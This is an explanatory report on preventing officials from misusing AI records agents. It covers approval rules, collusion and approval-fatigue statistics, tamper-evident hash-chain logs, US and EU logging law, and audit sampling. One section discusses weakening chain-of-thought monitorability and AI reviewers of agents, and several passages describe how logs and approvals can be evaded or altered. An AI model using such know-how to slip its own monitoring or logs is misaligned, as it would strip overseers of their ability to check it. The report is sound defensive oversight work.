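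The guidance is mainly about agents that make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Its examples of actions that need approval are resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. An official who looks up his former partner's address can't be made to forget it, even though the lookup changes nothing in the database and so seems harmless by those standards. An agency therefore has to judge impact and reversibility for the person in the records as well as for itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) came closer to this in July, when it advised requiring human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

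Applied to the example agency, the test might give these rules:

| What the official asks the agent to do | Why it matters | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open the vehicle record of someone named in the case | Routine work with limited harm | No approval |
| Find the address of someone with no link to the case | Nobody can undo the disclosure | Approval before the search |
| Combine a person's movements, relatives and finances in one profile | Reveals far more than any single record | Approval before the searches |
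| Report a car's location every evening | One request produces months of tracking | Approval with an end date |
| Add a warning flag or suspend a payment | Other officials will act on the change | Approval before the change takes effect |

Any request to delete logs also needs a second person's approval.

For actions with moderate stakes, the joint guidance suggests having other AI agents give the approval, with a person joining them only when the stakes are high. Software could read all 40,000 tasks a day, but a second model given the same false story about a witness is likely to make the same mistake, particularly if both models come from the same developer. It also can't go and ask a detective's partner whether the witness exists. AI reviewers are probably more useful for adding tasks to the queue for human review than for removing them.

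### When a colleague is willing to help

A two-person rule fails if the second person takes part in the misuse. The Hall County, Georgia, deputy who ran ten license-plate searches for a co-worker resigned in September 2026. The Institute for Justice lists another deputy there who resigned that month after asking a co-worker to search for people she knew. The institute does not say whether the two cases are connected.

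The first deputy took a considerable risk for someone else by running the searches himself. Approving a colleague's request would have been easier to do and to excuse, because he could have said he believed her explanation. Anyone willing to run such a search would presumably be willing to approve one.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the approver. Suppose 1 percent of colleagues would knowingly approve an improper request, and an investigator may pick any of 50 people. The chance that at least one of the 50 would help is:

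1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If the software assigns one of the 50 at random, the chance is 1 percent. The 39 percent assumes the investigator can work out who would help without approaching someone who reports him. Friends often know this about each other, so letting him choose his approver is dangerous even if most of the office is honest.

Random assignment loses most of its value if an investigator can withdraw a refused request and try again. Fifty attempts, each with a new approver, would bring the chance of reaching a willing one back to 39 percent. The software should therefore send any later request about the same person to whoever refused the first one, or at least show the new approver the refusal.

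A sergeant may also approve a request from the chief out of fear. Approvers from another office, who do not report to the official or need his approval for their own requests, would find it easier to refuse. A six-officer police department has no other office, and everyone in it knows everyone else. Small departments would have to share approvers across a county or state, which would open their case files to outsiders.

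### When the approver stops reading

Honest approvers can also fail by approving requests without paying attention. The closest recent evidence comes from programmers who use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. It used to ask for permission before many of its actions, which led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

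Approvers may be reading requests carefully even if they approve almost all of them. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably safe and routine. At the example agency, at most 500 of the 200,000 tasks sent for approval each year are improper, so an approver who made no mistakes would still approve more than 99.7 percent of them.

Tests that use commands known to be dangerous are more informative. Hyrax, a website that summarized Anthropic's results, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

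These results may not carry over directly to a government office. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic checks, so it had a reason to emphasize the weakness of manual review. Claude Code users also approve their own agent's work, whereas an official approver would be checking a colleague and have to answer for the decision. The classifier's advantage may also be smaller in an office, because a search for a former partner can look exactly like a search for a witness, while a command that deletes files looks dangerous to anyone who understands it.

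Suppose, more optimistically, that approvers miss 20 percent of improper requests through inattention and that 1 percent would collude. An approver then stops a request only if they are both honest and attentive, so the share that gets through is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 21 percent

If the agency requires two approvers who decide independently, both have to fail, and the share falls to 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4 percent. The result depends heavily on how attentive the approvers are:

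| Improper requests that honest approvers miss | Get past one approver | Get past two independent approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 21 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 51 percent | 26 percent |
| 86 percent, as in the Claude Code tests | 87 percent | 75 percent |

A second approver doubles the cost and helps most where the first was already doing well. The two approvers' mistakes are also rarely independent, because both read the same request. Suppose one approver misses 20 percent of improper requests. Two approvers would miss 4 percent if their mistakes were independent, but about 11 percent if half of the requests missed by one had a story good enough to fool anybody. An agency would often do better to give one approver more time and better information.

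Even inattentive approvers could catch someone who keeps searching. If each improper request had an 87 percent chance of approval, an official who made ten would get all of them approved about one time in four. With 50 requests, the chance would be less than one in 1,000. Many of the officers who stalked partners searched hundreds of times, and a single refusal followed by an inquiry could have ended the tracking. The calculation again assumes that approvers judge each request independently, but a story that works once may work every time. Requiring approval also offers little protection to someone whose address an official needs only once.

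Five full-time approvers would each read 160 requests a day, more than three times the number at which the Claude Code testers had almost stopped noticing danger. The agency could instead have 50 people each read 16 a day, which would take each of them about 48 minutes. It could also mix in improper test requests about invented people to see who was still reading. Two per approver each month would come to 1,200 a year, more than all the real improper requests. Approvers would then see improper requests more often, which should help them stay alert.

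### What the approver needs to see

The approver may be reading a fluent request that the agent wrote, without the odd details that might have made a colleague suspicious. People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. No published test appears to have measured how government approvers respond to AI-written requests for personal records.

The approver should therefore see the official's own words first, with anything the agent added clearly marked. The screen should then show the name of the person being searched for and any link between that person and the case, which the software should take from the case file itself. It should also show how often this official has searched for the same person and whether anyone has refused a similar request. An approver might question a fourth search in a week for someone described as a witness, even if they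 would not have questioned the first.

The Air Force's requirement that each person be able to recognize an unauthorized act is hard to combine with random assignment. A detective on the same team knows the case and could tell immediately that it has no such witness, but is also most likely to be the requester's friend. A stranger from another office is less likely to collude but has to learn about the case in three minutes. A reasonable compromise is to choose randomly among people in other offices who handle the same kind of case, and to let them open the file and call the case supervisor. Some approvals would then take ten minutes rather than three. If one in ten did, the average would rise to 3.7 minutes and the agency would need about six approvers rather than five.

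Approvers do not need to see the search results. If they saw them, every approval would disclose a private address to one more person, who might be one of the ten misusers.

### Approving a plan or each step

An agent can present its whole plan for approval before it begins, or it can ask before each step. If each task takes five queries, step-by-step approval would turn 800 requests a day into 4,000 and require 25 full-time approvers. They would also see only one step at a time. An approver who sees a whole plan to find out where a woman lives, works and parks might ask what she has done, but a registry search followed by an address search looks routine.

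The Claude Code figures give some support for approving plans. According to the site Hyrax, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed but only about 3 percent of individual requests. Hyrax's interpretation is that programmers read plans carefully and approve single steps by reflex. But programmers often send a plan back because they would prefer a different design, which may account for some of the rejections. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how well people detect danger, though it suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single request.

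An investigation plan cannot name people who have not yet been identified, such as the owner of the gray pickup. It can limit the agent to specific information, such as the registered owner's name, address and open cases, and require the agent to request approval again before looking up anyone else. If one in four approved tasks needed such an extension, approvals would rise from 800 to 1,000 a day, requiring a little over six full-time approvers.

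The software that connects the agent to the databases has to enforce the boundary, because a model might misread it or an official might persuade the model to ignore it. The approval should also apply to one exact version of the plan. Otherwise an official could get approval to search for a real witness and then replace her name with another person's. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends integrity checks on an agent's task definitions, which would reveal whether someone had changed the instructions.

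The agent can prepare changes to records, such as a warning flag or a suspended payment, as drafts. The approver can then compare each draft with the existing entry before the change takes effect. A change is easier to judge than a search, because the approver can see the whole action and check the evidence for it.

### Emergency access

When a child has just disappeared, even a short wait for approval may be too long. The Air Force allows people to break its two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to their safety or to the security of a weapon, but they must immediately report to a supervisor that they did so. It does not count war exercises as emergencies. An agency's emergency exception could similarly exclude training and system tests, which several officials in the recorded cases gave as excuses.

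NIST calls this kind of exception an audited override. The agency decides in advance which roles may use it and under what conditions, such as a threat to human life, and the system records each use. NIST also recommends that emergency accounts expire automatically after a set period, so that an administrator does not have to close them.

For an AI agent, the override should skip the wait for approval and leave the other limits in place. An investigator who claims an emergency could get four hours of access to records about one missing person and the people closest to her, but not an exemption from approval for the rest of the shift. The agent would not need to delete or alter existing records during those four hours. The software could notify the investigator's supervisor and the approval office as soon as the search began. An official who knows they will be notified may hesitate to call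 his search an emergency.

If an approver were always on call, many urgent requests would not need the override, because three minutes is less time than officers usually take to reach a scene. The remaining emergencies should be few enough to check properly. If 5 percent of the tasks that need approval went through as emergencies, there would be 40 a day. One full-time reviewer, spending ten minutes on each, could compare them all with emergency calls and case files by the next working day. The reviewer should come from outside the official's chain of command, and an official whose claim has no matching call should lose the override until he explains the claim.

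Forty emergency claims a day comes to 10,000 a year, an average of five per investigator. An investigator who misused the agent and claimed an emergency for each of his 50 improper tasks would have ten times the average. Investigators who search for missing children would also have high totals, but their claims would match calls that other people had made.

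## Keeping logs that the user cannot avoid or alter

A supervisor can check an investigator's emergency claims against real emergency calls only if the agency recorded the claims where the investigator couldn't edit them. Approvals, refusals and searches need the same protection. In the plate-reader cases, the system recorded each search, so prosecutors could later count hundreds or thousands of them. AI agents make logging harder, because one instruction can set off many searches that no person typed or watched.

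### What a log entry needs to contain

The log entry below records a fictional task at the example agency. An investigator has asked for his former partner's address and described her as a witness.

| Field | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Task | Number 6,204,118; began October 14 at 16:38:07, finished at 16:41:34 |
| Official | Investigator 0417, car-theft team, on shift, signed in with his own card |
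| Agent | Records agent 3.2, the exact model version, and version 12 of the agency's instructions to it |
| Instruction | "Need current address and vehicle for a witness in the Mill Street case. The address on file is out of date." Her name and date of birth follow |
| Stated purpose | Locating a witness (the official's choice from a menu) |
| Case | Mill Street warehouse; open; Investigator 0417 is on the team |
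| Queries | 1. Case file, by name: no match. 2. Address database, by name and date of birth: one record. 3. Vehicle registry, by name and address: one record |
| Data returned | Address record 88-20417, version 6; vehicle record 31-77265, version 2 |
| Changes to records | None |
| Refusals and approvals | No refusals; Approver 0093 opened the request at 16:39:50 and approved it at 16:41:20 |
| Later use | The official reopened the answer at 22:10 on his phone; he never added it to the case file |

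The investigator wrote that the woman's address on file was out of date, but the first query showed that the case file didn't mention her. The approver could have noticed this but approved the request after 90 seconds. The investigator looked at the address again that night and never added it to the case file. A busy detective might forget to update a file, so the log entry doesn't prove misuse, but it gives a reviewer good reason to question him. If the log had left out his instruction, the query results and the later use of the address, the task would have looked ordinary.

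The agent's version matters because the same instructions can produce different behavior after an update, as they did when Anthropic moved its incident-response agent to a newer model. If an official says the agent ran a search he never asked for, a reviewer has to know which version to test.

A log of the data a search returns can expose a conflict of interest that the stated purpose conceals. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* mentions a San Francisco officer who came under investigation for using plate readers to look for his wife's stolen car. He could truthfully have given "stolen vehicle" as his reason. The case came to light because he posted a picture of the car on social media and an officer from a neighboring jurisdiction saw it. A log that identified the car's registered owner could have revealed his connection to the car without the post.

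How an official later uses an answer is the hardest field in the log to fill. Software can record that the official downloaded, forwarded or reopened the answer, but not that they photographed the screen or memorized an address it contained.

The software around the model should write each log entry, and the model should be unable to edit it. Otherwise an official could ask the agent to leave a search out of the log.

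### A log that records only "agent searched database"

A poorly configured system might record the same task as three lines, each with a time, the name of the agent's service account and the words "agent searched database". A reviewer could not tell who had made the request, whom the search concerned or what it returned. If every investigator's agent used that account, the example agency would collect 50 million such lines a year.

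A good agent log kept separately from the database's log helps only if someone can match the entries in the two. The agency's agents run about seven queries a second during working hours. If the clocks on the agent's software and the database differ by 30 seconds, any one log entry could match about 200 queries. The agent's software should therefore send the task number with every query, along with a token naming the official, and the database should store both.

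Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, describes similar failures in ordinary computer security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in August 2026 that a fully connected log source can still be useless because its data arrives late, lacks key details, carries unreliable timestamps or survives only as summaries. With agents, someone also has to set up the logging. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells customers they need to create a central store and configure logging on each of their AI platforms. Without it, the company says, security teams can't see what the agents are doing or what data they are accessing.

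### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

Suppose Investigator 0417 has a friend who administers the log. The friend opens entry 6,204,118 and replaces the woman's name with that of a real witness. If the log were an ordinary file, nobody could detect the change.

Tamper-evident logging makes such a change detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, it would take impractically long to find a second text with the same hash.

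Each new entry's hash covers the entry's own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

When the friend changes the name, the hash of entry 6,204,118 changes. The next entry's hash depends on that hash, so it no longer matches, and neither does any later hash in the log.

The friend can repair the damage by recalculating every later hash. Even at the end of the year, that takes fewer than 4 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a minute. The chain is useful only if someone outside the friend's control keeps a copy of a recent hash. If the software sends the latest hash to the inspector general every hour, the friend's repaired chain won't match the inspector general's copy. He could still change an entry before its hash is sent. The agency handles about 5,000 tasks in a working hour, so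 at most about 5,000 entries would be exposed at any time. Sending the hash every minute would reduce that to fewer than 100.

### Checking one entry among 10 million

A chain makes it hard for an outsider to check a single entry. Suppose the woman sues, and the agency gives her lawyer entry 6,204,118. To confirm that the entry is genuine, the lawyer would also need every entry after it, up to the next hash held by the inspector general, and those entries could contain thousands of other people's names.

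A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. With eight log entries, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one, called the root. The agency gives the root to the inspector general or publishes it.

To check entry 3, the lawyer hashes it and combines the result with the hash of entry 4. She combines that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and then with the hash covering entries 5 to 8. If the final result equals the published root, the entry is genuine. She needs three hashes from the agency and sees none of the other seven entries.

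Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 3 hashes are enough for 8 entries (2³) and 24 are enough for about 16.8 million (2²⁴). The example agency's 10 million tasks a year require 24, because 23 would cover only about 8.4 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 768 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. If the agency logged each of its 50 million queries as a separate entry, the proof would need 26 hashes.

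A similar short proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's tree, in the same order. Whoever holds the roots should ask for this proof with each new root. Otherwise, an administrator could alter the log, build a new tree from it, and publish the new root without being noticed. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

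### Searches that never reached the log

A matching root proves that an entry was in the log when the agency published the root and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If an official used a colleague's login, the log will show the colleague's name. A search that nobody logged has no hash and leaves no gap in the chain.

Searches can go unlogged in several ways. An administrator might switch logging off for a minute, or an official might copy the agent's key and search the database directly. An agency might also accidentally leave a new tool unconnected to the log, as seems to have happened with an FBI filter tool whose searches went unrecorded.

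A second log helps with most of these. The agent's software records the task, and the database separately records every query it receives. Software can then compare the two each night:

| Agent's log | Database's log | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Query present | Same query present | Normal use |
| Nothing | Query present | Someone searched without the agent, or the agent's logging was off |
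| Query present | Nothing | The database's logging failed, or someone deleted the line |
| Nothing | Nothing | No search, or a search that both logs missed |

Comparing the logs cannot distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row. If an official exports a list of addresses and searches it on his own laptop, the database records the export but not the searches. An administrator who controls both logs can also remove the query from each before the next hash is sent. The agency should therefore put different people in charge of the two logs and immediately send at least one copy to storage that neither they nor the official can change.

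CISA treats the choice of which logs to put in immutable storage as one of an agency's most important. According to Zorz, its guidance separates logs that must be immediately searchable, logs that can sit in cheaper storage until needed, and logs that need "immutable, evidentiary handling". For insider misuse, the agent's task entries and the matching database queries belong in immutable storage. CISA also advises against keeping the only lasting copy in an analytics program, which may discard details as it takes in the data. CISA describes logging systems as security-critical because anyone who compromises them can hide an attack and corrupt the evidence.

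Flock makes a similar promise. Its spokesperson, Holly Beilin, told The Marshall Project that nobody can change the company's audit logs after the fact, so an officer who abuses the system can't hide it. This may well be true, but outsiders would need something like a published root to check it. The same article reports that prosecutors accuse a Milwaukee officer of running more than 170 searches for a woman he was dating and her ex-boyfriend over about two months. He has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is right, a log he couldn't alter didn't deter him, perhaps because he expected nobody to read it.

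### Logging rules in Europe

The EU has the most specific rule for police. Article 25 of its Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to make police and similar bodies log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in their automated systems. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. It must also identify, "as far as possible", who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. The data protection authority can ask to see the logs.

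The EU adopted the directive in 2016, but much of it suits agents well. "Combination" seems to cover an agent that merges a person's movements, relatives and finances into one profile, though the directive doesn't specifically require a justification for that step. The words "as far as possible" are a weakness, because an agency whose database records only a service account might argue that it couldn't identify the official, even though it had chosen a design that made identification difficult.

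Britain wrote similar requirements into law while it was still an EU member, and has since dropped one of them. *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that police no longer need to log why their staff accessed or disclosed personal information. The change took effect two months after the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* became law.

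The recorded cases offer some support for dropping the requirement to give a reason, since officers who misuse a system can easily type a false one, while honest officers spend time typing true ones. But a false reason is useful evidence once somebody checks it. Investigator 0417's remark about an outdated address exposes him, and without it he could later invent whatever story best fitted the facts. AI agents also weaken the case for dropping reasons, because the official has to type an instruction anyway and the software can store it without any extra work from him.

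### Logging rules in the United States

The current federal rule on logging is *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo issued on May 22 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a stricter memo from 2021. Agencies must keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must support eleven activities, including determining which identity was behind an operation, which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and how much and what type of data an incident affected.

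The memo is mainly about hackers, although it also covers "anomalous system or user activity". Its eleven activities don't include establishing the purpose of a search, its case or the instruction behind it. An agency might satisfy the identity requirement with the name of the agent's service account, since the agent uses that account to access the database. Investigator 0417's searches would not look anomalous to software designed to detect intruders. Splunk, a company that sells log software, points out that agencies may now drop "low-value data sources" if they can still meet the memo's objectives. The record of a routine address search may be the only evidence against an official, even though it has little value for catching a foreign hacker.

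A year is also short for this kind of misuse. The Braselton police chief allegedly tracked his former girlfriend's car for about 13 months, and the NSA learned in 2011 of a search from 2004. Splunk notes the old federal rule required agencies to keep logs for 30 months. OMB says keeping vast quantities of data without clear use proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. That is a good reason not to keep every network event for years, but entries for agent tasks take up little space. At 20 kilobytes per entry, the example agency's 10 million tasks a year would take 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The memo sets only minimums, so an agency may keep these entries longer.

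Agencies had a poor record of following the old rule. *Cybersecurity* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline to reach the advanced level of logging. Seventeen of them were at the lowest level, labeled "not effective". Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other things. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully carry out the logging requirements, and as of May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open. Some of the failures may be due more to the 2021 rule than to the agencies, since OMB itself later called parts of it unworkable. An open recommendation also means only that the agency hasn't given GAO enough evidence to close it. GAO now plans to measure agencies against the new memo.

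The new deadlines run from the publication of CISA's guidance, which a press release carried by Targeted News Service dates to August 20, 2026:

| Deadline | What agencies must have done |
|---|---|
| November 18, 2026 | Written a logging plan |
| December 18, 2026 | Reached Level 1 |
| February 16, 2027 | Reached Level 2 |
| July 6, 2027 | Reached Level 3 |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of how many agencies submitted plans on time. Level 1 requires an inventory of at least 70 percent of a system's equipment and software, and usable logs from at least half of that inventory, so a system could pass with logs from only 35 percent of the total. Agencies don't have to hash their logs regularly until Level 3, and the memo never requires them to chain the entries or give the hashes to anyone else. Level 4, which has no deadline, adds two-stage approval for disposing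 of old logs.

The memo exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems, which may have stricter rules. It also doesn't apply to state and local police, who account for nearly all the known plate-reader cases.

### What records law leaves out

Agencies also have to follow the Federal Records Act, which covers documents worth preserving as evidence of the government's work, whereas security logs are meant to let somebody later reconstruct what happened on a system.

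The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), the August memo on AI material made for "personal convenience", applies only the Records Act and sets no security policy, but its treatment of audit trails is still a concern. These trails are the histories of queries and results that many AI products can keep. According to the memo, some products let users switch the trail on or off, and a trail that an employee keeps only to refresh their own memory is probably a personal file. An agency may also keep a trail of everything its employees do. That trail becomes a federal record if, for example, the security department captures it to investigate suspected misuse of resources.

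Logging has to start before anyone suspects misuse, because an agency that waits until then will have no record of what the official did earlier. An official who can turn logging off could also do so just before an improper search. For agents that can access personal records, only the agency should be able to turn logging off, and only with a second person's approval.

The National Archives also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude merely retains. If an agent runs on a vendor's computers, the official's original instruction may therefore exist only there. The agency's contract should require the vendor to send it the log as the agent works, because the vendor may have deleted the log by the time an investigator asks for it months later.

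### Why the model's written reasoning is a weak record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning seems ideal to log because it reads like an explanation of every search. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, called it a "unique opportunity" for safety because people could check it for signs that a model intended to misbehave.

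More recent evidence is less encouraging. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run on leading models before their release. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and reasoning text, so the trend affects a method already in use.

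AISI is mainly concerned with agents that misbehave on their own. When an official misbehaves, the agent's reasoning has a further weakness, because a model deceived by his story will reason as if it were true. For Investigator 0417's task, it might write that the witness needs to be contacted, that the old address is out of date and that the registry may help confirm the new one. A reviewer could find this more persuasive than the official's two sentences, although it adds no facts.

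Zorz reports that CISA considers the output of AI log-analysis tools to be derived data rather than an authoritative record of events, and tells agencies to preserve its link to the original record. The same approach suits an agent's reasoning. If an official claims that the agent came up with a search by itself, the reasoning may show where the idea came from. But the stored instruction and the sequence of queries are stronger evidence, and an agency shouldn't discipline anyone based on the reasoning alone.

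### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log detailed enough to expose misuse is itself a dangerous database. The example agency's log would list everyone its investigators had looked into, including informants, witnesses and people who turned out to have done nothing wrong. If it also held the agent's answers, anyone who could read it could find the former partner's address without searching the address database.

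The sample entry reduces this risk by storing record numbers in place of the address. The ICO similarly recommends that a deletion log show who erased which record and when, but not keep a copy of its contents. It also says that if an officer is suspected of looking up a neighbor on the police computer, the log should help show what was available to the officer at the time. It is hard to meet both aims if the woman moves and the database overwrites her old address, because the record number alone can no longer be used to find what the investigator saw. Keeping old versions of the record in the address database, under tighter access limits, solves most of the problem. For the most sensitive searches, the agency could store an encrypted copy of the answer that only the inspector general's office can open.

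Officials also lose privacy, since their instructions may contain private remarks and the times of their searches show when they work and how quickly. Article 25 limits the use of logs to checking that processing was lawful, self-monitoring, protecting the data and criminal proceedings. The ICO reads self-monitoring as including internal discipline. Under that rule, a manager couldn't use the log to rank investigators by speed. The same limit would be sensible elsewhere, partly because staff who expect a log to be used against them for other reasons have more reason to switch to an unapproved chatbot. Each reading of the log should also be logged, since the people who review it could misuse it too.

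Removing an entry would break the chain. To be able to delete personal data it no longer needs, the agency can keep each entry's contents in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the contents and leaves the hash. Someone might still test guesses about the deleted contents by hashing a likely name and case number and checking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the contents before hashing them, and delete that number along with the rest.

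## Auditing the logs to find misuse

Investigator 0417's log entry contains enough to raise questions about him, but it is one of 10 million entries and is useful only if someone reads it. An agency can have staff read a random sample of tasks or every task of the most sensitive kinds, or it can use software to flag tasks that look unusual.

### Reading a random sample

A reviewer catches an improper task only if it falls in the sample and the reviewer recognizes it as improper. If the agency samples a share *s* of all tasks, and a reviewer recognizes misuse with probability *r*, the chance of catching any one improper task is *s* times *r*. Someone who runs *n* improper tasks escapes only if every one of them slips through, so:

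chance of catching the person = 1 − (1 − sr)ⁿ

Suppose the example agency reads 1 percent of its tasks, and its reviewers recognize half of the misuse they see. Someone who runs 50 improper tasks in a year then has about a 22 percent chance of getting caught that year (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The agency would expect to find about two of its ten misusers. Its reviewers would read 100,000 tasks a year, or 400 each working day, which at three minutes per task is full-time work for two or three people.

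| Share of tasks read | Full-time reviewers | 1 improper task | 10 improper tasks | 50 improper tasks | 500 improper tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 5 percent | 12.5 | 2.5% | 22% | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 percent | 50 | 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

These figures assume that a reviewer's chance of recognizing misuse is the same for every task, whoever ran it. This assumption makes the method look more effective than it is. If half of the misusers have a cover story that fools every reviewer and the other half have one that fools none, reviewers still recognize 50 percent of improper tasks on average. But reading 20 percent of the log would then expose only about half of the misusers with 50 tasks, and reading more would not expose the rest. The extra time would be better spent phoning case supervisors.

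Of these methods, only random sampling lets an agency estimate how much misuse there is. Every task has the same chance of selection, so the agency can scale up from what it finds. In a sample of 100,000 tasks, the example agency would expect five improper ones and recognize two or three. If it knows that its reviewers recognize half, it can estimate a total of about 500. With numbers this small, a single year's estimate would be very rough, and in about one year in 12 the reviewers would find nothing, so several years of samples would be more useful.

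Governments increasingly require audits of license-plate searches. By August 2026, 13 US states had such laws, according to a count by New York University's Policing Project reported by The Washington Post. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes an executive order in Missouri that has required monthly audits since the end of September. The effect of such a rule depends on how much of the log somebody reads, because a department can report that it held an audit whether it glanced at 1 percent of the log or studied 20 percent.

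### Reading every sensitive task

An agency can instead read every task in a few sensitive categories, as Congress ordered in 2024 for certain FBI searches about Americans. If 2 percent of the example agency's tasks are sensitive, reading all 200,000 of them each year takes five full-time staff. An official who looks up one person's address once would then have a 50 percent chance of getting caught, compared with 0.5 percent under the random sample.

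The same 2 percent may already have needed a colleague's approval, so the agency would be paying for two readings. The second is still useful because a reviewer can check a month later whether an address ended up in the case file, which an approver can't know in advance. The agency could limit the second reading to approved searches whose results never reached a file. If one in 20 fell into that group, there would be 40 to review each working day, and at ten minutes each, that would take less than one full-time person. Investigator 0417's search would be among them. He could avoid this by adding his former partner's address to the Mill Street file, but then his colleagues would see it and might ask who she was.

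Reviewing every sensitive task misses misuse that falls outside the categories an agency has chosen. A single license plate search looks routine, so an agency might not class it as sensitive, yet most of the recorded stalking cases consisted of plate searches. Because the review happens after the task, it doesn't delay honest investigators, but it also comes too late for the person whose address the official wanted.

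### Software that flags unusual tasks

Logs quickly grow too large for the available staff to read. Flock can let police across the country search a town's cameras, and Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that one small Virginia town, which promised to review all such searches, would have to review about 150,000 a week. Even at 30 seconds each, that would take 31 full-time reviewers, probably more people than the town's police department employs.

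In anomaly detection, software reviews the logs first. It learns what ordinary activity looks like, then measures how far each new task departs from it. It may consider the hour, the kind of record, the number of earlier searches for the same person, and whether that person is connected to the case. If a task departs from the norm by more than a threshold set by someone at the agency, the software issues an alert.

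Suppose the example agency buys a detector that catches 90 percent of improper tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper ones. In a year, it would flag 450 of the 500 improper tasks and 99,995 of the 9,999,500 proper ones. Reviewers would get about 100,000 alerts, and one in 223 would be real. On a typical working day, they would have to open about 400 alerts to find two cases of misuse, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before they had found both.

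The detector is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but the base rate of improper tasks is low. When only one task in 20,000 is improper, even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 proper tasks.

An agency can make the detector much less sensitive without missing many misusers. A stricter setting might catch only 50 percent of improper tasks but wrongly flag just one proper task in 10,000. It would produce about 1,250 alerts, or five a day for reviewers, and 250 of them (one in five) would be real. Someone who runs 50 improper tasks would still be almost certain to trigger at least one alert. The stricter setting would mainly miss people who misuse the agent only once or twice. Their chance of never triggering an alert would be one in two after one improper task and one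 in four after two.

### Scoring people instead of tasks

The software can also add up each investigator's activity over a year and flag people whose totals look suspicious. Suppose it again catches 90 percent of misusers but wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent investigators, twice the error rate of the first task detector. It would then flag nine of the ten misusers and about 40 of the 1,990 innocent investigators, so nearly one in five of the people flagged would be misusers.

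The improvement comes from the higher base rate, since one investigator in 200 misuses the agent while only one task in 20,000 is improper. Reviewers also read 4,900 tasks a year instead of 100,000 if they study the 100 tasks that contributed most to each person's score.

| Method at the example agency | Tasks read in a year | Chance of exposing someone with 50 improper tasks | Chance of exposing someone with one |
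|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1 percent | 100,000 | 20 to 22% | 0.5% |
| Every sensitive task | 200,000 | 50% to nearly 100% | 50% |
| Flagged tasks, first detector | About 100,000 | 50% to nearly 100% | 45% |
| Flagged people | 4,900 | Up to 90% | Close to zero |

The lower figures in the third column apply if a misuser's cover story fools reviewers either every time or never. The figure for reading every sensitive task also assumes that all the misuse falls in the sensitive categories. The 45 percent for a single task is a high estimate, because a lone search often looks ordinary.

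A stalker could carry on for 12 months if the agency scored people only once a year. If it scored them monthly with the same 2 percent error rate, about 40 innocent investigators would be flagged each month. More than a fifth of honest staff would be flagged at least once a year if the errors fell at random, but in practice some jobs would draw more false flags than others. An investigator of domestic violence looks up the same few women far more often than a car-theft investigator does, so the software should compare people who do the same job. Even then, a flag is only a reason to look at somebody's work, and four out of five people flagged at the example agency have done nothing wrong.

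### Why stalking stands out and a single look-up doesn't

Repeated misuse is easier for an audit to find because reviewers have more chances to come across it, as the sampling formula shows, and because the repetition is itself unusual. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Deer Park, Texas, who allegedly searched for one plate 165 times over several months. A former Milwaukee officer secretly looked up a romantic partner's location 124 times, according to court documents cited in CNN's story on Flock's new controls. Few cases require an officer to check one car that often, particularly when a watch list would do it automatically. A simple rule that flagged anyone who searched for the same plate more than 20 times without a linked case would have caught both officers.

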